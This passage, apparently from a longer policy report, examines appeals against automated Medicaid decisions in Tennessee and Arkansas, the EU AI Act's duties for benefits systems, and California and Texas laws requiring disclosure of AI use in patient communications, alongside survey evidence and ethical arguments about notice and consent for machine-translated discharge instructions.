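The 84% in the first row shows that an appeal was usually worth making, so many of those who did not appeal may have lost coverage they could have kept. The figure is not the error rate for all of TennCare's decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and some probably won by sending in a missing document.

At most about half of the 179,000 people who received the 95-page citation appealed on time. The court's figures give the number of appeals, 88,604, but not the number of people who appealed. The real share must be lower than half because some people appealed more than once. Hill's family and lawyers, for example, filed three appeals for him in 2019.

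Appeals reveal only some errors. A fault that sends letters to the wrong address is especially hard to detect through appeals, because it keeps people from learning that they can appeal.

### Benefits during an appeal

An appeal protects a sick person much better if she keeps her coverage while she waits. Of the 6,706 appeals that reached a hearing, 3,206 took more than 90 days to get there. TennCare's policy is to continue coverage in such cases, but about 800 people did not receive continued coverage.

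Carlissa Caudill had severe lung disease and received SSI, which automatically entitled her to TennCare. But TennCare ended her coverage for two months in 2019, after closing her appeal because she had not identified its mistake. She avoided medical care during those months, partly because TennCare had told her she might have to repay the cost of care she received during an appeal. TennCare later restored her coverage from the date it had ended, so it could pay bills from that period, but she had already gone without treatment.

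A later rule from the Arkansas Department of Human Services continues ARChoices benefits automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out. This helps people who do not know to ask for continued benefits, but they still have to appeal.

### What has happened since the Tennessee ruling

TennCare made several corrections during the lawsuit. After a court session in March 2022, it followed the court's recommendation to rewrite a sentence about who could have an appeal hearing. It replaced the 95-page citation in December 2022. In September 2023, it added questions about past SSI to its forms so that people could supply information TEDS had missed.

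After the August 2024 ruling, Crenshaw ordered the two sides to try mediation. If it fails, he will hold a hearing to decide what TennCare must do, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs. In the *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), he confirmed that his ruling was not yet final and that the time to appeal had not begun. It is unclear whether the mediation has produced a settlement. The people who did not testify may therefore still be waiting to get their coverage back, even though he ruled that the state violated their rights.

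### What the EU AI Act would add

The European Union's AI Act puts some of these checks before and alongside the decision. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. An authority that uses one has three duties that bear directly on the problems in Arkansas and Tennessee:

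- Before first using the system, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights, including who could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and how those affected can complain.
- It must tell people that it is using a high-risk AI system to make decisions about them or to help make them.
- If a decision significantly affects someone and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

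An explanation of the main elements should have included the category TennCare had used for Guyton. He would still have had to ask for the explanation, and his family would have had to know that another category existed.

The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then generally have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly first. The amendments do not expressly postpone the right to an explanation, but they do postpone the definition of a high-risk system, on which that right depends, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it yet.

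The Act might not have covered either American system, because it defines AI by a system's capacity to infer how to produce its output, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A European agency could therefore avoid these duties by replacing a machine-learning system with fixed rules, even if claimants understood the new decisions no better. If those decisions were fully automated, EU data protection law would still give claimants a right to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

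## California's disclosure law and the limits of informed consent

People in Tennessee could dispute a decision about their coverage only once the state had made it. Medicine has a safeguard that comes earlier, because a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before treating her. Consent has four elements:

- disclosure: the doctor tells her what matters to the choice, including risks and alternatives
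- understanding: she takes in what the doctor has told her
- voluntariness: she is free to say no
- capacity: she is able to weigh the choice and make it

Disclosure has had the most attention, partly because legal disputes over consent have often been about information that doctors withheld (*Informed consent and bioethical advances in clinical settings*). *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) quotes a common legal test that requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant when deciding whether to accept a procedure. A page of instructions is not a procedure, and this doctrine generally doesn't require American doctors to tell patients which software they use, so some states have passed separate laws.

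People often use "consent" loosely for several arrangements that give a patient different things. Suppose software has translated her discharge instructions into Vietnamese:

- With notice, the hospital tells her that software translated the page, and she doesn't have to agree to anything.
- With consent, the hospital asks her first and uses the software only if she agrees.
- With a right to refuse, she can turn the translation down and still get care.
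- With a right to reach a human, she can talk to someone about the page, even if she had no say in how the hospital produced it.

California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires notice and a way to reach a human, but it does not require consent or give patients a right to refuse.

### What AB 3030 requires

Since January 2025, the law has applied to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics, and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024) defines this as information about the patient's health status. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments, billing and other clerical matters. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), the bill's author narrowed it to clinical information before it passed.

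Each message must include a notice that generative AI produced it. The form of the notice depends on the medium:

| Medium | Where the notice must appear |
|---|---|
| Letters, emails and other occasional messages | Prominently at the beginning |
| Chat and other continuous online exchanges | Prominently throughout |
| Audio | Spoken at the start and at the end |
| Video | Prominently throughout |

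The message must also give clear instructions for contacting a human health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person. The law sets no time limit for a reply and doesn't require this person to speak the patient's language.

The law requires neither the notice nor the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message. It doesn't define a review, and a reviewer who trusts the software too much can make things worse. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a later bill includes the bill author's citation of a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased model.

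The state enforces AB 3030 against hospitals and clinics through its existing licensing rules. The Medical Board of California or its osteopathic counterpart handles violations by physicians. The law has no provision for patients to sue.

### A chatbot reply, a portal message and a leaflet

If a patient asks her clinic's chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, the clinic must keep the notice on screen throughout the chat, because the answer concerns her health. It doesn't need the notice if she only wants to move an appointment. The requirement is less clear if she asks what ibuprofen is for, because a general answer may not relate to any patient's health status. A clinic can't predict what people will ask, so it is safest to show the notice every time. The law doesn't apply if she asks ChatGPT at home, because the clinic isn't using it.

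If AI drafts a portal message (a reply sent through a clinic's patient website) and a doctor reads and reviews it, AB 3030 requires no notice. UC San Diego Health still includes one, which states that part of the text "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*. The committee that chose this policy had debated whether it was necessary, since doctors use other shortcuts without mentioning them.

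The translated leaflet is the hardest case. AB 3030 defines generative AI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", including text. A legal commentary on LexBlog takes "synthetic" to mean output the system has created anew, as a large language model does. A Vietnamese translation consists of new sentences, so the definition probably covers it, especially if a general-purpose language model wrote it. But a hospital that uses older translation software could argue that the software only converted a doctor's text.

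The exemption for reviewed messages also fits translations badly. The reviewer must hold a California health care licence or certificate, which translators normally don't have. So even if a qualified translator corrects every line of the leaflet, as the federal rule on critical texts requires, the hospital apparently still has to print the AI notice. But a Vietnamese-speaking nurse's review could remove the need for the notice, even if she didn't meet the federal definition of a qualified translator. Review by a doctor who had read only the English original shouldn't count, because the patient receives the Vietnamese text, but AB 3030 isn't explicit about this.

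California's law does not specify what language the notice must be in. A hospital could print the notice in English at the top of a page in Vietnamese and claim to have complied. The patient could reasonably reply that the notice must indicate "to the patient" that AI produced the message, that the instructions must be clear, and that English isn't clear to someone who can't read it.

### How Texas differs

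Texas passed two disclosure laws in 2025. The broader one, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026 and is part of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025). If a health care provider uses AI "in relation to health care service or treatment", it must tell the patient no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, but can be a link to a web page. The law also requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which would cover a benefits chatbot.

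Unlike California, Texas has no exemption for messages that a clinician has reviewed. But Texas doesn't require a way for patients to reach a human, and a clinic might try to cover years of messages with one notice at the first appointment.

This law may not cover the translated leaflet either. The phrase "in relation to" is broad enough to include it, but the provider has to disclose that the patient "is interacting with" an AI system, and a patient reading a printed page is not doing that. Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when the patient interacts with such a system, which would exclude the leaflet.

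The other law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, has since September 2025 required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI to diagnose or recommend treatment, and to review the records the AI creates. Translating instructions a doctor has already written is neither diagnosing nor recommending treatment.

Only the Texas attorney general can bring a case under House Bill 149, so patients cannot sue. A provider that corrects the violation within 60 days avoids a penalty. Otherwise, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it could have corrected and at least $80,000 for one it couldn't. A hospital could therefore leave out the notice for a year, add it when the attorney general writes, and owe nothing to the patients who never saw it.

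Italy's law goes further than either state's. Since 2025 it has required disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

### What patients want to be told

Most patients want to be told when AI is used in their care. In surveys cited by Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), 63% of American adults said it was "very true" that they wanted to be notified, and 60% would be uncomfortable with a doctor relying on AI. In a smaller study, *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 participants (66.7%) thought it important to be told about every use, though in discussion some cared little about being told when AI was used to schedule appointments.

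Patients seem to want notice more than a right to refuse. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, surveyed 21 members of patient advisory councils at an American hospital network. On a five-point scale, their agreement averaged 4.48 for informing all patients about AI and 3.33 for letting them opt out. But 20 of the 21 were White, and 17 had a university degree. They may find it easier than most patients to question a doctor, so they may see less need for a formal right to opt out.

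A minority see no need for notice. One man interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he wouldn't ask about either. That makes sense when the doctor can tell whether the tool worked, but the doctor can't tell with the Vietnamese leaflet, and the patient has to use it herself.

Hospitals may worry that a notice will put patients off. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this in late 2023 on 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies that either GPT-3.5 or doctors had written to imaginary patients' messages. The researchers labelled some replies as AI-written and others as human-written, sometimes falsely,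 and left the rest unlabelled.

Participants were satisfied with 85.0% of the AI's replies and 75.6% of the doctors'. The label had a smaller effect. Participants were satisfied with 78.0% of replies labelled as AI-written, 82.0% of those labelled as human-written and 81.0% of those without a label. The similarity of the last two figures suggests that people assume a human wrote a message unless told otherwise. If so, when a hospital doesn't disclose that AI wrote its messages, many patients will wrongly believe a human did.

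The researchers also asked participants to rank five possible notices. The favourite, which 33% of the 893 respondents put first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." It may be popular because it is reassuring, but it would mislead patients if software had written the message and Dr. T. had only approved it. A hospital that chooses its notice by popularity may therefore hide what patients want to know.

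Details about the software can affect choices much more than a bare label. For Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 3,000 American adults imagined having a rash that an AI system would diagnose, and chose between pairs of visits. Each detail changed the chance that they would choose a visit:

| Detail | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
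|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| A clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on data representing the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the federal drug and device regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

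*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from 340 American patients who compared labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Good performance, regulatory approval, a clinician's oversight and an explanation of what the AI added to usual care each made people more likely to accept the device. Details about data privacy and how faults are handled mattered less.

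These people were responding to facts that researchers had made up. As Bracic and colleagues point out, patients probably can't evaluate a system's performance themselves, so a hospital could win their trust with a number it had never properly tested. All the participants in that study spoke English. People who need a translated leaflet might care most about whether anyone who reads their language has checked it, a factor neither experiment included.

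There is less evidence about what patients do after receiving a real notice. *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* discusses a review of AI in health communication in which no study measured trust directly.

### When a hospital should tell patients, and when it should ask

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and two colleagues proposed a middle course in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025. They start from the legal test of what a reasonable patient would find significant, and the surveys suggest that AI often meets it. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they argue that telling patients about every tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and reduce their trust.

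The hospital should therefore set a policy for each tool on whether to ask patients for consent, tell them the tool is being used, or do neither. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello bases this decision on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given how likely errors are to reach patients and how severe the harm could be. The second is whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, by opting out or by changing their behaviour to protect themselves.

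An alarm that warns nurses of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, could do great harm if it failed, but a patient can do little with the knowledge that it exists. The case for telling a patient about an unreviewed leaflet is strong, because an error goes straight to her and could change her dose, and she can protect herself by calling an interpreter before she takes the medicine. Mello and her colleagues were mainly concerned with tools that a human oversees, so the case is stronger still when nobody who reads Vietnamese has seen the page.

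Some ethicists think disclosure can do harm. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that if software is too unreliable, the hospital should fix it, restrict it or stop using it. He argues that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce that risk. He also sees a double standard, since nobody expects doctors to warn patients about their own unconscious biases.

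Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent can make an operation permissible, because the patient decides what she values, but can't make a faulty tool accurate. They also criticise "front-door consent", in which patients must sign a long form on arrival or go elsewhere. A hospital should first establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and only then work out which choices belong to the patient.

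This is a good answer to a hospital that wants to hand out Somali translations as bad as those in the Seattle test and have families sign for them. It is less helpful when a translation is flawed but better than what the patient would otherwise get. She might prefer an imperfect page tonight to a reliable one on Monday, depending partly on her circumstances, such as whether her daughter reads English. Hatherley is also writing about software that advises clinicians, who can weigh its advice against other evidence, but a doctor can't do that with a translation he can't read.

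Not disclosing the use of AI also has drawbacks. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wanted to know who had made the AI and whether it had harmed anyone, and pointed out that she could ask neither question without knowing that AI was involved. Stein and colleagues consider it paternalistic to reject disclosure altogether because it might sometimes do harm.

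The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a hospital can tell patients about the software and remain fully responsible for it, as long as courts do not treat the notice as a waiver. The danger Hatherley describes arises when a warning excuses the hospital from responsibility, as the warnings on some legal chatbots may excuse their providers.

### Consent to a translation at two in the morning

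Each element of consent is harder to achieve when the patient and the hospital can't read each other's language. Disclosure can fail if the same software translates the notice. "A translator has not checked this page" could lose its "not", as the warning about ibuprofen did, and the patient would then trust the page more than if she had seen no notice. The hospital can prevent this cheaply by having a human translate the standard wording in advance.

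The hospital may also not know what error rate to disclose. Suppose it has tested 20 Khmer leaflets and found one serious error. The measured rate is 5%, but with so few leaflets the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. For a language it has never tested, the hospital can tell the patient only that it doesn't know the rate. A reasonable person would want to hear that, but it doesn't help the patient much in deciding.

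*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) argues that patients from groups poorly represented in a model's data may have good reason to refuse it. A Khmer speaker who turns down the software may be judging the evidence correctly, and staff shouldn't assume she is afraid of technology.

The patient also has to understand the notice and be capable of deciding. Patients leaving an emergency department may be in pain, sedated or exhausted. Speaking little English does not make a patient incapable of deciding, but staff can't judge her understanding if they can't talk to her. A proper discussion of risks and alternatives therefore needs a qualified interpreter. Once the interpreter is on the phone, he can read her the instructions, and she then only has to decide whether she also wants the machine translation to take home.

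Whether a patient freely consents to an AI translation depends on what happens if she refuses, as it does when staff offer her an AI interpreter. If the alternative is a page in English, or waiting until Monday, nearly everyone may accept the translation. The hospital would be wrong to take this as evidence that patients find the software good enough.

Temsah and colleagues argue that a patient's refusal doesn't oblige a hospital to maintain a complete second service without AI. That is reasonable for software that works in the background of every department. The argument is weaker for translation in the United States, where hospitals already have to provide qualified interpreters and have a human translator review critical texts. A patient's signed consent would not excuse a hospital from that review, because the duty depends on the text's content.

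Stein and colleagues suggest matching the procedure to the risk. Low-risk tools would need only a notice. For medium-risk tools, such as software that writes up a consultation, the patient would say yes or no. High-risk tools would need full informed consent, as would medium-risk tools if refusing them could harm the patient. They don't discuss translation, but under their scheme one hospital might need different procedures for different languages. A Spanish leaflet that a translator has reviewed would need only a notice. An unreviewed Khmer leaflet would need full informed consent, because the software is less reliable in Khmer and going home without a translation is also risky.

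### What a useful notice would contain

Mello lists six things to disclose: that the hospital is using AI, what it does, roughly how it works and what the clinician's role is, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it (including for different groups of patients), and what choices the patient has. This is a good list for a hospital's website, but too long for the top of a leaflet. For the Vietnamese patient, a human translator could prepare something like this, with figures from the hospital's own tests:

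> A computer translated this page from English. No translator has checked it. We tested 200 pages in Vietnamese, and 6 had a mistake that could harm a patient. Before you take any medicine, call this number. An interpreter will go through the doses with you for free at any hour. You can also ask for a page translated by a person, which will be ready on Monday. Your care will be the same whatever you choose.

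AB 3030 requires only the notice's opening sentence and some version of the telephone number. The error count is for her own language, not an average across all languages. The notice also lets her compare the translation with the real alternatives, including how long each would take. The hospital should attach the English page as well so the interpreter can work from the original.

A hospital that had never tested its Vietnamese translations would have to replace the third sentence with "We do not know how often these pages contain mistakes." Some managers would test the software to avoid printing that sentence.

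The telephone number is useful only if someone answers in Vietnamese. Suppose 300 patients a month receive the leaflet, half of them call, and each call takes eight minutes. The hospital would need 20 hours of interpreting a month. If it pays for only two hours, most callers will wait or give up, and they won't have the choice described in the notice.

Even a good notice may not change what patients do. Cavalier, Bracic, Zhu and their colleagues measured satisfaction, trust and preferences, but not whether a notice helped anyone avoid a mistake. A hospital could test this by giving half its patients the full notice and the other half a one-line notice, then having an interpreter call everyone the next day to ask how they are taking their medicine.
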